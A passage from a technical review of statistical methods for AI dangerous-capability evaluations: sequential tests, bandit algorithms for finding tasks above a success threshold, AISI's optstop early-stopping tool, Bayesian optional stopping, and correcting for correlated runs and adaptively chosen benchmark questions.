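The choice of rule made almost no difference to the time needed to sort every task, but APT took about 50 times as long as HDoC to find the first one above the threshold. APT is slow because it concentrates on the tasks closest to the threshold, which take the longest to confirm as above it. In another simulation, based on a drug trial, one arm's average was exactly at the threshold, and APT identified no good arm in 100,000 trials, while HDoC identified its first after about 112.

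HDoC can still be slow when all the dangerous tasks are close to the threshold. With three tasks at 55% and seven at 45%, it took about 7,080 trials to identify the first dangerous one. *lil'HDoC* (2024) adapts the algorithm to such small gaps.

Another approach is to search first and then confirm the result separately. *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation* (Zhang, Fiez and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed number of adaptive trials to pick the most promising option, then tests it against a control in a fresh experiment. A safety tester could confirm a suspected capability in the same way. However, the method can't show that every task in a suite is below the threshold, because only one option reaches the second stage.

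### Murphy sampling

A tester doesn't know in advance whether any task is above the threshold. If one is, the tester should give nearly all the trials to the task with the highest success rate. If none is, the tester should spread them over all the tasks, with the most for those closest to the threshold. For the weaker invented model, the ideal shares range from 7% of trials for the task it never completes to 46% for the task it completes 5% of the time.

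Kaufmann and colleagues looked for a sampling rule that works in both cases. They asked whether the lowest of several averages is below a threshold, as when an employer wants to know whether a group of workers includes a dangerously careless one. This is equivalent to the safety question if we count failures instead of successes, because a model's lowest failure rate across tasks is below 90% exactly when its highest success rate is above 10%.

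Two familiar rules for choosing which task to run each work well in only one case. *Thompson sampling* keeps a probability distribution over each task's success rate, draws one rate per task, and runs the task with the highest draw. It soon concentrates on the task with the highest success rate, which is ideal if that task is above the threshold. If no task is above the threshold, it keeps running that task long after the results show it is below. Choosing the task with the highest upper confidence limit is optimal for showing that every task is below the threshold, but it runs the other tasks too often when one is above.

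*Murphy sampling*, named after Murphy's law, changes one step of Thompson sampling. If none of the drawn rates is above the threshold, the tester discards the whole set and draws again. Once a set includes a rate above the threshold, the tester runs the task with the highest rate in that set. This amounts to always assuming that some task is above the threshold and guessing which one.

If a task is above the threshold, almost every set soon includes a rate above it, so the extra step changes almost nothing and the trials go to the task with the highest rate. If no task is above the threshold, the only sets kept are those in which some task drew a high rate, usually a task with less evidence against it. Suppose the tester starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, and a model then fails 20 trials of one task and 40 of another. Murphy sampling would give the next trial to the first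 task about 90% of the time. This keeps the evidence against the tasks in balance, and in the long run each task gets its ideal share of trials. The rule needs no tuning or forced exploration.

A tester can also fix Thompson sampling by dropping each task once the results show it is below the threshold, as HDoC does, so that testing moves on to the next one. Murphy sampling is therefore not the only way to handle both cases, but it needs no separate elimination step.

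Kaufmann and colleagues also improved the stopping rule. The average success rate over a group of tasks can't exceed the highest rate in the group, so the tester can pool the results. Suppose a model succeeds in two of five trials on each of five tasks. A gambler who spreads the stake evenly over all rates above 10% would turn one unit into only 2.5 on any one task, which is far too little for an alarm. On the pooled record of 10 successes in 25 trials, the same gambler would hold about 635. The tester could confidently conclude that at least one task is above 10%, but not which one. Pooling is less useful when one dangerous task is grouped with harmless ones, so the stopping rule covers groups of every size and requires more evidence to allow for choosing among them.

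In the simulations, results followed a bell curve with a known spread, and the threshold was zero. With ten arms evenly spaced from −1 to 1, some on the dangerous side, Murphy sampling took fewer trials on average than the confidence-limit rule under each of three stopping rules, and the average was lowest with the pooled stopping rule. With five arms from 0.5 to 1, all on the safe side, Murphy sampling took roughly as many trials as the confidence-limit rule, while Thompson sampling took far more. No run gave a wrong verdict, so the boundaries were probably stricter than necessary.

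### Several correct answers

A developer who has to fix a problem may want to know which task the model can do, not just that there is one. If several tasks are above the threshold, naming any of them is correct. *Pure Exploration with Multiple Correct Answers* (Degenne and Koolen, 2019) shows that having several correct answers can make a good algorithm perform worse.

Suppose two tasks both have a success rate of 30%. Confirming that either one is above the threshold takes about 20 trials to leading order, so the best plan is to pick one and ignore the other. Track-and-Stop, which divides trials in the way that would be ideal if the observed rates were the true ones, directs them all to whichever task has the higher observed rate. That task can change many times by chance, and the trials then end up divided between the two. If the split is even, the tester needs about 40 trials to confirm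 one of them.

Degenne and Koolen's solution, *Sticky Track-and-Stop*, puts the possible answers in an arbitrary order before testing. During testing, the algorithm keeps a range of plausible success rates for the tasks and finds every answer that would be the easiest to confirm for some rates in that range. It tries to confirm whichever of these answers comes first in the order, and switches only when the results rule that answer out as the easiest. As δ goes to zero, the average number of trials approaches the lowest possible.

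On a related problem with ten arms and several equally good answers, the sticky version needed about 16,000 trials on average, compared with 24,000 for the original. Degenne and Koolen set the error level at about 2 in 10³⁵ to show the long-run behaviour, so the one-third saving may not carry over to an evaluation with a 5% error level. Kano and colleagues point out that a tester who sticks to one task may miss another that would have been easier to confirm.

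If the policy only requires the tester to find out whether a dangerous task exists, the tester can pool the two tasks' results, and splitting the tests between them does almost no harm. Stickiness is therefore valuable mainly when the tester must name a dangerous task.

### Graded scores and several thresholds

An evaluator may give partial credit, such as the share of an attack's steps that a model completes. Cho, Meier and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Maximization for Pure Exploration*, extend good arm identification to any scores between 0 and 1, as long as each task's average stays constant. After each score X on a task, a gambler betting that its average is above τ multiplies the money by

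1 + λ(X − τ), with λ = (p̂ₐ − τ) / (τ(1 − τ)),

where p̂ₐ is the average score before that trial. The gambler sets λ to zero while p̂ₐ is below τ, and keeps it low enough that one bad score can't wipe out the money. A second gambler bets that the average is below τ. The tester settles a task when either gambler reaches 2K/δ, which is 200 for five tasks at a 5% error level. For plain successes and failures, λ makes the multiplier equal to the likelihood ratio between the observed rate and the threshold.

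Cho and colleagues choose tasks with an algorithm designed to earn the highest total score. It suits the search for a single dangerous task because the task on which the model scores best is also the quickest to confirm.

They ran 200 simulations of ten tasks scored as success or failure, with two tasks above a 50% threshold and every success rate within ten percentage points of it. Their method found the first task above the threshold after 827 trials on average, compared with 1,898 for HDoC and 24,675 for the APT rule. It sorted all ten tasks in 10,319 trials, compared with about 28,000 for the others. The sampling rule hardly affects the number of trials needed to sort all the tasks, so the stronger test probably accounts for most of the improvement over HDoC. With graded scores that had the same averages, their method found the first task after 514 trials, compared with 1,894 for HDoC.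 These simulations, like those of Kano, Kaufmann, and Degenne and Koolen, drew results from assumed distributions and did not test a language model.

A policy may also count a task as dangerous only if the model passes several thresholds together, for example by both breaking into a network and escaping detection often enough. *Multi-Objective Good Arm Identification with Bandit Feedback* (Jiang, Hatano and Takimoto, 2025) reduces each task to its largest shortfall from any of the thresholds. Its algorithm favours testing the task whose largest shortfall looks smallest. It names a task once there is enough evidence that every average is at most ε below its threshold, and answers "none" once there is enough evidence that every task misses at least one threshold. Having M thresholds adds only a term of order ln M to the main term in the number of trials needed. The tolerance ε applies only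 below the thresholds, which suits a cautious policy. But if passing any one threshold would be dangerous, the tester should test each threshold separately, because requiring all of them would miss dangerous tasks that pass only some.

### One gambler for the whole suite

Dividing δ among the tasks makes each alarm harder to raise. Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026), in *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, avoid this by having one gambler carry the same money from task to task. If every task is at or below the threshold, no bet has a positive expected profit, however the gambler chooses the next task. The money is therefore an e-process for the hypothesis that no task is above the threshold, and the tester can raise the alarm when it reaches 1/δ.

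Suppose the threshold is 10% and a gambler starts with 1 unit, which is multiplied by 5 after each success and by 5/9 after each failure. Three failures on three harmless tasks would leave 0.17 units. Three straight successes on a fourth task would raise this to 21.4, above the 20 needed for an alarm at the 5% level, after six trials in total. If the tester used a separate gambler for each of five tasks, one gambler would have to reach 100 units to raise the alarm.

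SPRUCE, the sampling rule of Sandoval and colleagues, searches for the task on which the money can grow fastest while learning how to bet on it. In the long run, the money grows as fast as it would for a gambler who knew the best task and the best bet from the start. As δ goes to zero, the average time to an alarm also matches the lower bound.

*Demonstration Experiments* (Imbens, Masoero and colleagues, 2026) tests the same hypothesis with large-sample approximations. Its method doesn't require the tester to design bets for each kind of data, but Sandoval and colleagues' guarantee is exact at any sample size, which matters when successes are rare.

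The travelling gambler can raise an alarm but cannot clear the model, because a low balance may mean that the model is safe, or that the gambler has bet badly or not yet tried the dangerous task. A tester who wants to be able to do either can use each trial to update both the gambler's balance and a separate clearance test for the task tried. The tester raises the alarm if the balance reaches 20, and clears the model once every task has passed its own test at the 5% level. False alarms and false clearances then each have a probability of at most 5%, whatever rule the tester uses to choose tasks.

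## The UK AI Security Institute's tool for stopping evaluations early

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, an open-source package that AISI built for its evaluation framework, Inspect, to end tests early. It stops a test when an estimate is precise enough, which may be long before or long after it is safe to give a verdict.

### Repetitions, items and groupings

A benchmark run usually follows a fixed plan, such as 200 items with ten repetitions of each. optstop can end this plan early at two levels. It stops repeating an item once it has a precise estimate of the model's success rate on that item. It also drops the rest of a *grouping*, usually one model on one task, once it has a precise estimate of the average rate across the items.

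For the average, optstop uses a hierarchical Bayesian model. Each item i has its own success rate θᵢ, and the model assumes that

ln(θᵢ / (1 − θᵢ)) = μ + σzᵢ,

where μ describes a typical item, σ describes how much items differ, and zᵢ is a draw from a standard bell curve. The tester starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over μ and σ that stands for what is known before testing. The results turn it into a *posterior* distribution. An item with only one or two trials gets an estimate close to the group's average, while an item with ten trials keeps an estimate closer to its own record. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

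The software then draws thousands of plausible sets of item rates from the posterior and averages each set. The narrowest range that contains 97% of these averages is the *credible interval*. Under the default precision rule, the software stops testing the grouping when this interval is less than five percentage points wide.

The second rule, stabilisation, is a fallback for noisy tasks. optstop fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops if the line is nearly flat. Interval widths shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trials, so the curve flattens on every task, including those whose interval still contains the threshold. AISI's explanation that a flat line means more data would add no information is therefore too strong. In practice the rule rarely matters, and at its default settings it would not have triggered in any of Pilditch's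 nine main tests.

For graded scores, such as marks from 0 to 10, optstop estimates the most common mark. If no mark stands out, it stops once it has a precise measure of how spread out the marks are. This approach is a poor fit for dangerous capabilities. If a model scores 0 on most attempts at an attack and 10 on a few, the most common mark is 0, but the tester is looking for the 10s.

When scoring is pass or fail, optstop has a safeguard that gives some protection against stopping too early when successes are rare. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. Pilditch tested this on synthetic data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, testing stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, testing ran to 910 trials and the estimate was 0.8%. However,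 the safeguard in this experiment applied to any estimate below 10%. At the default setting of 1%, an estimate of 2.7% might not have triggered it. The default also doesn't widen the interval for a model that succeeds 5% of the time, though such a rate would matter under many policies.

*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives a way to guard against rare successes with a stated error rate. The tester calls a success rate "practically zero" only when a whole confidence sequence lies below a chosen small value. optstop could not support a very small value. For numerical stability, it never lets an item's rate fall below 0.25%, so every model would look dangerous against a threshold of 0.1%.

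Evaluators can adopt the tool in stages. They can run it on a finished evaluation (post-hoc mode), let it record where it would have stopped while the full evaluation continues (shadow mode), or let it skip trials (live mode). AISI's *Early Stopping*, a page of the Inspect documentation, explains that Inspect calls the stopping code before each trial, and the code can skip the trial and return a reason. The log lists every skipped trial, so an outsider can audit the decisions.

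This mechanism works with any stopping rule, including the earlier five-step procedure for sorting tasks. The code can skip trials but cannot choose which one comes next. This limitation matters mainly when the tester is searching for a single dangerous task.

### How much of the saving comes from the plan

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, covering three kinds of scoring, each at low, middle and high performance. The pass-or-fail settings were GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard mathematics problems (about 5% correct), GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions (50%) and GPT-4o on a general knowledge test (83%). In the other six, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did writing tasks with answers limited to 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens. Each setting had about 200 items and ten repetitions, and ran in shadow mode so that Pilditch could compare the shortened run with the full one.

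optstop would have removed between 57% and 97% of the planned trials. The range was 59% to 84% for pass-or-fail scoring and 93% to 97% for continuous scores, which carry more information per trial. On a 100-point scale, the shortened runs differed from the full ones by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

These percentages depend heavily on the original plan. The mathematics test stopped after 318 of 2,000 trials, a saving of 84%. If the plan had been 400 trials, stopping at the same point would have saved 20%. The science test stopped at 815 trials, so it would have run to the end of a 500-trial plan. In a smaller design with 100 items and five repetitions, the savings on two pass-or-fail tests were 52% and 46% at the same target width.

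Pilditch also tested random samples of a fixed size, equal to the number of trials at which optstop stopped, and their pass-or-fail scores were within 1.7 points of the full run. So optstop helps mostly by finding how many trials are enough, and 2,000 was far more than this target required. Ten attempts on a cyber range are far too few to meet it, so optstop would let all ten run. AISI accepts that the tool saves less on evaluations with fewer trials, but points out that cutting even a few long trials can free a lot of compute. Evaluators could use that compute for longer runs, since AISI has found that evaluations with limited token budgets understate what models can do.

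Agreement with the full run doesn't show that the interval contains the true rate. In a separate simulation without early stopping, Pilditch found that intervals with a nominal level of 94% contained the true average only about 80% of the time. Most of this gap arises because the interval describes the average over the items in the test, while the simulation compared it with the average over the whole population from which the items came. Here, differences between items and random variation between repetitions contributed equally to the uncertainty, so an interval that allows only for variation between repetitions is too narrow by a factor of √2 and should contain the population average about 82% of the time.

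The interval may be about right if a policy concerns these particular items, but it is too narrow if the items represent a wider class of tasks. The same distinction separated two readings of Anthropic's 2023 threshold.

### Precise estimates and clear verdicts

Suppose a policy sets τ at 10%. A tester could aim for an ordinary 95% interval of ±5 points, or stop as soon as the evidence supports a verdict at a 5% error level. The last column below uses the boundary from the gambler who spreads the stake evenly. Both calculations assume that observed rates match the true rates.

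| True rate | Trials for ±5 points | Interval | Trials for a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 113 | 3% to 13% | 3,130 |
| 15% | 196 | 10% to 20% | 510 |
| 60% | 370 | 55% to 65% | 5 |
| 90% | 138 | 85% to 95% | 2 |

At a rate of 60%, the precision rule uses about 370 trials, although five can be enough to show whether the rate is above or below the threshold. At 8%, it stops after 113 trials, before they have shown this. The number of trials it needs depends on how much the results vary, and they vary most at a rate of 50%, wherever the threshold is. optstop's default target is stricter but has the same problem. If the trials are independent, it would take about 1,800 at a rate of 60% and about 550 at 8%, where the interval would run from 5.5% to 10.5% and still contain the threshold.

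Precision is the better goal when nobody has settled on a threshold, or when readers will want to compare the result with several thresholds. It also limits how much testing is done when the true rate is close to a threshold. Knowing that a rate is between 3% and 13% may be enough for a policy, as long as the tester reports the case as undecided.

### What a credible interval promises

A tester who needs a verdict could keep optstop's statistical model and stop when the credible interval lies entirely on one side of τ. This would remove the waste at 60%, but it would not cap the probability of a false clearance for every true rate.

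Pilditch justifies early stopping by the *Stopping Rule Principle*: a posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so the reason for stopping doesn't affect it. That is correct. If the success rates of many models follow the prior, then 95% of tests that end with a 95% posterior probability that the rate is below τ reach the right verdict, whatever the stopping rule. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves a general version of this result. However, this guarantee is an average over the prior, and the error rate for a model with a particular success rate can be much higher.

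For example, suppose the tester starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, then runs up to 88 trials and clears the model as soon as the posterior probability of a rate below 10% reaches 95%. The tester would clear the model at trial 28 with no successes, 45 with one, 60 with two, 75 with three or 88 with four. Adding up the probabilities of the sequences that reach one of these points shows that the tester would clear a model with a true rate just above 10% in about 12% of tests.

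These are the earlier fixed designs for a one-sided 5% test, each shortened by one trial, so the Bayesian rule amounts to applying an ordinary test five times. The average guarantee still holds because most models the tester clears have rates well below 10%. The errors fall mainly on models just above the threshold, where the evaluation matters most.

de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, demonstrated the same effect in simulations that stopped once the posterior odds reached 10 to 1. When they drew the true effect from the prior, the stated odds were accurate. When they fixed the effect at one plausible value, the stated odds were clearly too high on average. With a fixed sample size, the distortion was much milder.

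They conclude that only people who would bet on their prior can fully rely on the average. Few priors are ones that people would bet on. One common default for success rates makes a rate within one percentage point of 0% or 100% ten times as likely as a rate between 49% and 51%, and most of the Bayesians they asked would not bet on that. optstop's default prior puts about 95% of its weight on typical success rates between 5% and 95%, but someone testing a very hard attack may well expect a rate below 5%.

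*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) reports the opposing argument of the statistician Frank Harrell, that a decision-maker needs the probability that a conclusion is right given the results, which a long-run error rate doesn't provide. An error cap indeed doesn't give the probability that the particular model being tested is dangerous, whereas a posterior probability does so only for someone who accepts the prior. The developer who chooses that prior may have a commercial interest in clearance. The cap holds whatever anyone believed beforehand, which is a good reason to require it when the parties don't trust one another.

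### Can pooling and good priors save trials?

A defender of optstop can reply that capping the error at every possible rate wastes trials, because evaluators know a lot before they start. Pooling does save trials. The science test needed only 815, whereas the default target would take about 1,880 independent trials at a 50% success rate. Presumably GPT-4o was consistently right on some items and consistently wrong on others, so its average varied less by chance than it would across independent trials. The saving is legitimate if the policy concerns those items and repeated runs of an item do not influence one another. Pilditch acknowledges that correlation between runs would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

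Informative priors are riskier. Suppose a developer's previous model succeeded in 2 of 100 trials, and the tester uses the resulting posterior as the prior for the new model's success rate. The prior probability that the new model's rate is above 10% is 0.2%, so a rule that requires 95% confidence clears the model before its first trial. The rule does this every time, even if the new model's true rate is above 10%.

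Medical statisticians have studied this trade-off. In *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019) conclude that outside information typically can't increase a trial's power if the false-positive rate must stay strictly controlled. *Bayesian methods*, a paper about sepsis trials, defends an informative prior but accepts that its planned analysis gains power by letting the false-positive rate exceed 5%. A stricter standard of proof would cancel that gain.

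A sequential tester has another option because the test's length can vary. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) divides the prior density at each possible rate by the posterior density. At the true rate, this ratio is a martingale that starts at 1, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Keeping only the rates whose ratio is below 1/δ therefore produces a confidence sequence, and its guarantee holds whatever the true rate is.

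If the prior treats all success rates as equally likely, the ratio equals the money held by the gambler who spreads the stake evenly. The same posterior can therefore give either guarantee, depending on how the tester reads it. With a 10% threshold, clearing a model that never succeeds takes 69 trials under the stricter reading, instead of 28.

A prior concentrated near the true rate can still help here by making that gambler's bets more effective, which usually shortens the test. The prior must give some weight to every possible rate, but a badly chosen one lengthens the test without raising the error cap. Setting the prior is probably the best use of results from earlier models.

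### Checking the error rate by simulation

In January 2026, the US drug regulator, the FDA, published draft guidance on Bayesian trial designs. The FDA's summary says that the usual false-positive criterion may not suit trials that borrow outside information. As Ji describes the guidance, sponsors set a success criterion in advance, usually a posterior probability, and show, often by simulation, how the design would perform across realistic scenarios. They can adjust the criterion until it controls the false-positive rate or, if the FDA agrees, judge the design by Bayesian measures.

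An evaluator could treat optstop in the same way:

1. Choose a true average rate just above τ, and decide how much items differ and how strongly repeated runs are correlated.
2. Generate artificial results, and run the complete procedure on them, including the stopping rule and any cap on trials.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and count the false clearances. If the rate is about 5%, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points.
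4. Try other plausible combinations, and tighten the rule until the worst one is within the cap.

None of this requires running the AI model, and for the simple rule above, the exact calculation replaces simulation. Raising the required posterior probability from 95% to 98% lowers the false-clearance rate over 88 trials from 12% to 4.8%, but a model that never succeeds then needs 37 trials to be cleared instead of 28.

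A simulation covers only the cases that somebody thought to include, while Ville's inequality covers every success rate and stopping rule, as long as its assumptions hold. A hierarchical model has no comparably simple worst case, because the error rate also depends on how the items differ. Pilditch's tests checked whether shortened runs match full ones, and the next step would be to measure false clearances near a threshold.

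### Planning the looks in advance

*Group sequential testing*, the method that Arviv and colleagues adapted from clinical trials, controls the error rate directly. The tester collects results in batches, calculates after each batch how many standard errors separate the score from the threshold or from another model's score, and stops if that number passes a cut-off. In the version devised by the statistician Stuart Pocock, the cut-off is the same after every batch, but it is stricter when more batches are planned. For a two-sided 5% error level, it is 1.96 standard errors for one planned batch, 2.41 for five and 2.56 for ten.

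Arviv and colleagues tried this on stored results from 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The benchmark combined six datasets with about 14,400 examples. Stopping once the interval was within ±2.5 points cut the number of examples by 80%. As with optstop, some of this saving came from planning more examples than were needed, since going from 8,000 examples to all 14,400 narrowed the interval only from 2.9 points to 2.7.

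They then added the threshold-crossing rule. They stopped testing a model once they were confident its score was below 60 points, and tested the others until their intervals were within ±2 points. The rule discarded 86 models early. Across all models, testing used 30% of the examples, compared with 50% under the precision rule alone. The experiment didn't measure how many of the 86 were discarded wrongly, so it supports the method's efficiency more than its error rate.

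The error guarantee requires independent observations, a number of looks fixed in advance, and a test statistic that approximately follows a bell curve. The last assumption is reasonable for Arviv and colleagues, who began with 600 examples per model, but it fails badly when successes are rare. After ten failures in ten trials, the estimated success rate and its estimated standard error are both zero. The formula then gives an interval of zero width, and a tester who trusted it would clear the model against any threshold.

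Exact probabilities avoid this problem. The 98% rule above is in effect an exact group sequential test with four looks, at trials 37, 55, 72 and 87. It clears a model with a true rate of 2% about 92% of the time and uses 53 trials on average, whereas the fixed design with about the same power uses 76. A tester who can plan the looks may prefer this test to a confidence sequence, which takes longer but lets the tester look any number of times and extend the test if the result is unclear.

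## Choosing benchmark questions adaptively

When a policy sets its threshold on a model's average success rate over a bank of questions, the tester only has to decide whether that average is above or below the threshold, however much the questions differ in difficulty. If the bank has thousands of questions, the tester also has to choose which ones to run.

Trials on questions of unequal difficulty can still be i.i.d. if the tester draws a question at random before every trial. The methods for a single task then apply unchanged, as they do for the suite average in Anthropic's 2023 threshold.

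### When 200 runs count as 36

Problems start when the tester draws a few questions and runs each one many times. Runs of the same question share its difficulty, so a success on the first run makes a success on the second more likely. The *within-question correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between questions. If the tester draws k questions at random and runs each m times, the results are as informative about the bank's average as

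km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent runs. Statisticians call the denominator the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work on surveys in 1965.

With 20 questions, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 200 runs count as about 36. For a model with a 50% average, the 95% interval is about ±16 percentage points instead of the ±7 that 200 independent runs would give. More questions again help far more than more repeats:

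| Plan | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|
| 20 questions, 10 runs each | 36 |
| 20 questions, unlimited runs each | 40 |
| 100 questions, 2 runs each | 133 |
| 200 questions, 1 run each | 200 |

Correlated runs can push a sequential test's false-alarm rate far above its intended limit. Suppose a model always succeeds on half the questions and always fails on the rest, so its average is exactly 50%. The tester draws one question at random and runs it six times. Half the time, all six runs succeed. The gambler, who multiplies the stake by 1.8 after each success, then goes from 1 to 34, above the 20 needed for an alarm. The false-alarm rate is already 50% instead of 5%.

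In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured this correlation by running AI agents up to 64 times per question on two benchmarks. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests whether a model can combine facts from several documents. Ten runs of a question are worth 2.7 independent runs at a correlation of 0.30, and 1.3 at 0.77. Mustahsan and colleagues regard a high correlation as a good sign because it means the agent behaves consistently, but it also means that repeating a question adds little to a tester's estimate of an average.

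Questions can also be near-copies of one another. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, contains about 45 variants of each underlying rule. The correlation within a rule averages 0.90, so the whole benchmark is only as informative as about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation widens the confidence interval for a model that scores 75% from ±1.2 points to ±7.5.

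Asking a language model to score the same item repeatedly has the same weakness. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

Kaur's sample sizes for safety benchmarks also assume roughly independent trials. Certifying a harm rate below 1% takes 299 independent responses, all of them clean. Five clean responses to each of 60 prompts would give 300, but if responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to only about 100 independent ones.

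As with optstop's intervals, these corrections matter only when the questions represent a larger bank. If a policy concerns only the 20 questions in the first example and the tester runs them equally often, the same 200 runs estimate the average as precisely as 400 independent draws would.

### Correcting for the choice of questions

Choosing questions in response to earlier results can bias the average success rate. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time on half the questions and never on the other half, so its true average is 30%. A sampling rule designed to find successes will soon favour the first half. If 95% of trials go there, the raw success rate is 57%, and it approaches 60% as the rule becomes more selective. Running more trials under this rule makes the tester more confident in the wrong estimate without correcting the bias.

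The earlier bandit methods avoid this problem because they evaluate each task using only its own results. To evaluate an average, the tester has to correct for the sampling rule, which is possible if the rule picks questions at random with known probabilities.

Let N be the number of questions and q(i) the probability of choosing question i in the next trial. The tester counts a success on question i as 1/[N q(i)] and a failure as 0. If the success rate on question i is pᵢ, the expected score is

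Σ q(i) × pᵢ / [N q(i)] = (1/N) Σ pᵢ,

which is the average the tester wants. The probabilities cancel, so they can change after every trial, as long as the tester sets them before seeing the next result and gives every question some chance.

In the example, a success in the first half counts as 0.5/0.95 = 0.53, and a success in the second half would count as 0.5/0.05 = 10. The expected score is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.53 = 0.30, the true average.

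Unequal sampling can make the scores much noisier. If the success rate in the second half were 10% instead of zero, most of the variation would come from rare successes that each count as 10. The tester would then need about 2.4 times as many trials as with uniform sampling to estimate the average as precisely.

Predictions can reduce this noise. If p̂ᵢ is the predicted success rate on question i, and the next trial of that question gives a result Z (1 for success, 0 for failure), the tester records

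Φ = average of all the predictions + (Z − p̂ᵢ) / [N q(i)].

The second term corrects the prediction error, and the same cancellation as before makes the expected value of Φ equal to the true average. This holds for any predictions made before the trial. Less accurate predictions need larger corrections, which make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

### Learning from earlier models

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, get the predictions from earlier models' results on the same questions. They describe each question by a short list of numbers, which can be thought of as the skills it requires, and each model by a matching list of strengths. How well the two match determines the predicted chance of success. Their method, Factorized Active Querying, works as follows:

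1. Fit the questions' numbers to the earlier models' results, and start the new model at the average of the earlier ones.
2. Give each question a sampling probability. Early on, favour questions that reveal most about the new model's strengths, and later those whose results are hardest to predict.
3. Draw a question, run the model on it, and calculate Φ.
4. Update the estimate of the model's strengths, and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

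The estimate is the average of the Φ values. By default, the method spreads 5% of the sampling probability evenly over the bank, so no result can have a weight above 20.

Wu and colleagues used results for about 2,200 older models from a public leaderboard to choose questions for testing about 2,200 newer ones. On MMLU-Pro, a bank of 12,000 knowledge and reasoning questions, 1,500 questions chosen this way gave an interval as narrow as about 7,500 random ones would. The 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time, falling short by less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets. The advantage was modest when only 0.1% of the earlier results were available. On a science benchmark with no earlier results of its own, predictions transferred from MMLU-Pro made each chosen question worth at most 1.32 random ones.

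The interval remains valid even if the new model does not resemble the old ones. An unusual pattern of abilities makes the predictions less accurate, which widens the interval but does not bias the estimate. This is a better use of earlier models' results than an informative prior that can clear a model before its first trial.

The guarantee no longer holds if a tester sets a question's probability to zero after its first run to avoid repeating it, and rescales the others, but keeps the original probabilities in the formula. Wu and colleagues tried this and found that the intervals missed the true score far too often at moderate and large budgets.

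Two other limits matter more for dangerous capabilities. The interval is valid only for a budget fixed in advance, so checking it after every question raises the chance of error above the stated rate. Like group sequential testing, it also relies on a normal approximation, which fails when successes are rare. If all the predictions are 1% and the model fails every question in a uniform sample, each Φ is zero and the interval has zero width.

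An exact guarantee is possible but can require very many trials. Wu and colleagues calculated that a standard exact bound would give an interval of ±157 percentage points with 1,200 trials and the default sampling floor.

### A guarantee at any stopping time

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses the same predictions to build a confidence sequence, so the tester can stop at any time. It gives two ways to bet against each possible average, m.

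The *betting construction* has the same form as the earlier bet on graded scores, with Φ in place of the score. Each trial multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(Φ − m).

The stake λ is positive if the gambler expects the true average to be above m and negative if below. If the true average is m, the expected value of Φ − m is zero, so the game is fair for any stake and any question the tester chooses.

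The gambler must never be able to lose more than they have, which limits the stake λ. If h is the smallest sampling probability of any question, Φ can be as high as 1 + 1/(Nh) or as low as −1/(Nh). A gambler betting that the average is below m can therefore stake at most 1/[1 − m + 1/(Nh)]. The term 1/(Nh) is 1 under uniform sampling but can be 20 with a 5% floor, because a success on a rarely chosen question could be weighted that heavily.

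Clearing a model then takes many more trials. Suppose the threshold is 10%, the model fails every trial, and the prediction for every question is zero. Under uniform sampling, each failure at the maximum stake multiplies the gambler's money by 1.053, and 59 failures clear the model at the 5% level. With the 5% floor, each failure multiplies it by 1.0048, and clearance takes 628 failures. The gambler has to keep stakes small in case a success occurs, even if none ever does. Hait (2026) points out in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* that some other betting constructions do not need a known limit on the weights.

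The second construction uses a *reverse information projection*. Many combinations of success rates have an average of m, and the gambler has to bet against all of them at once. The method finds the combination that would be hardest to distinguish from the predictions, by minimizing

Σ q(i) × kl(p̂ᵢ, pᵢ)

over all combinations that average m. It then multiplies the money by the likelihood of each result under the predictions, divided by its likelihood under that combination.

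For example, suppose the predicted rates are 60% on half the questions and 20% on the rest, an average of 40%, and the gambler bets against an average of 30%. With uniform sampling, the closest combination is about 46.4% and 13.6%. The multipliers are then:

| Question type | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rate 60% | 1.29 | 0.75 |
| Predicted rate 20% | 1.47 | 0.93 |

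A success on a harder question counts for more. For both types, the multiplier on the money is about 0.55 higher after a success than after a failure, so the expected multiplier depends only on the average success rate across the two types. It is exactly 1 whenever that average is 30%, whether the success rate is 30% on both types or 60% on one and zero on the other.

If the predictions are right, no other valid bet makes the money grow faster on average. To leading order, this gambler needs 114 trials to rule out 30% at the 5% level, compared with 133 for one who ignores the differences between questions. Wrong predictions do not affect the guarantee, but they slow this gambler more than they slow the betting construction, because the likelihoods are computed directly from the predictions.

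Hsu and Shekhar choose the next question using the two ends of the current interval, each of which has a gambler. Their rule sets the sampling probabilities to maximize the expected growth of the slower-growing gambler's wealth, so that neither end lags far behind. They mix this rule with uniform sampling and with a rule that improves the predictions.

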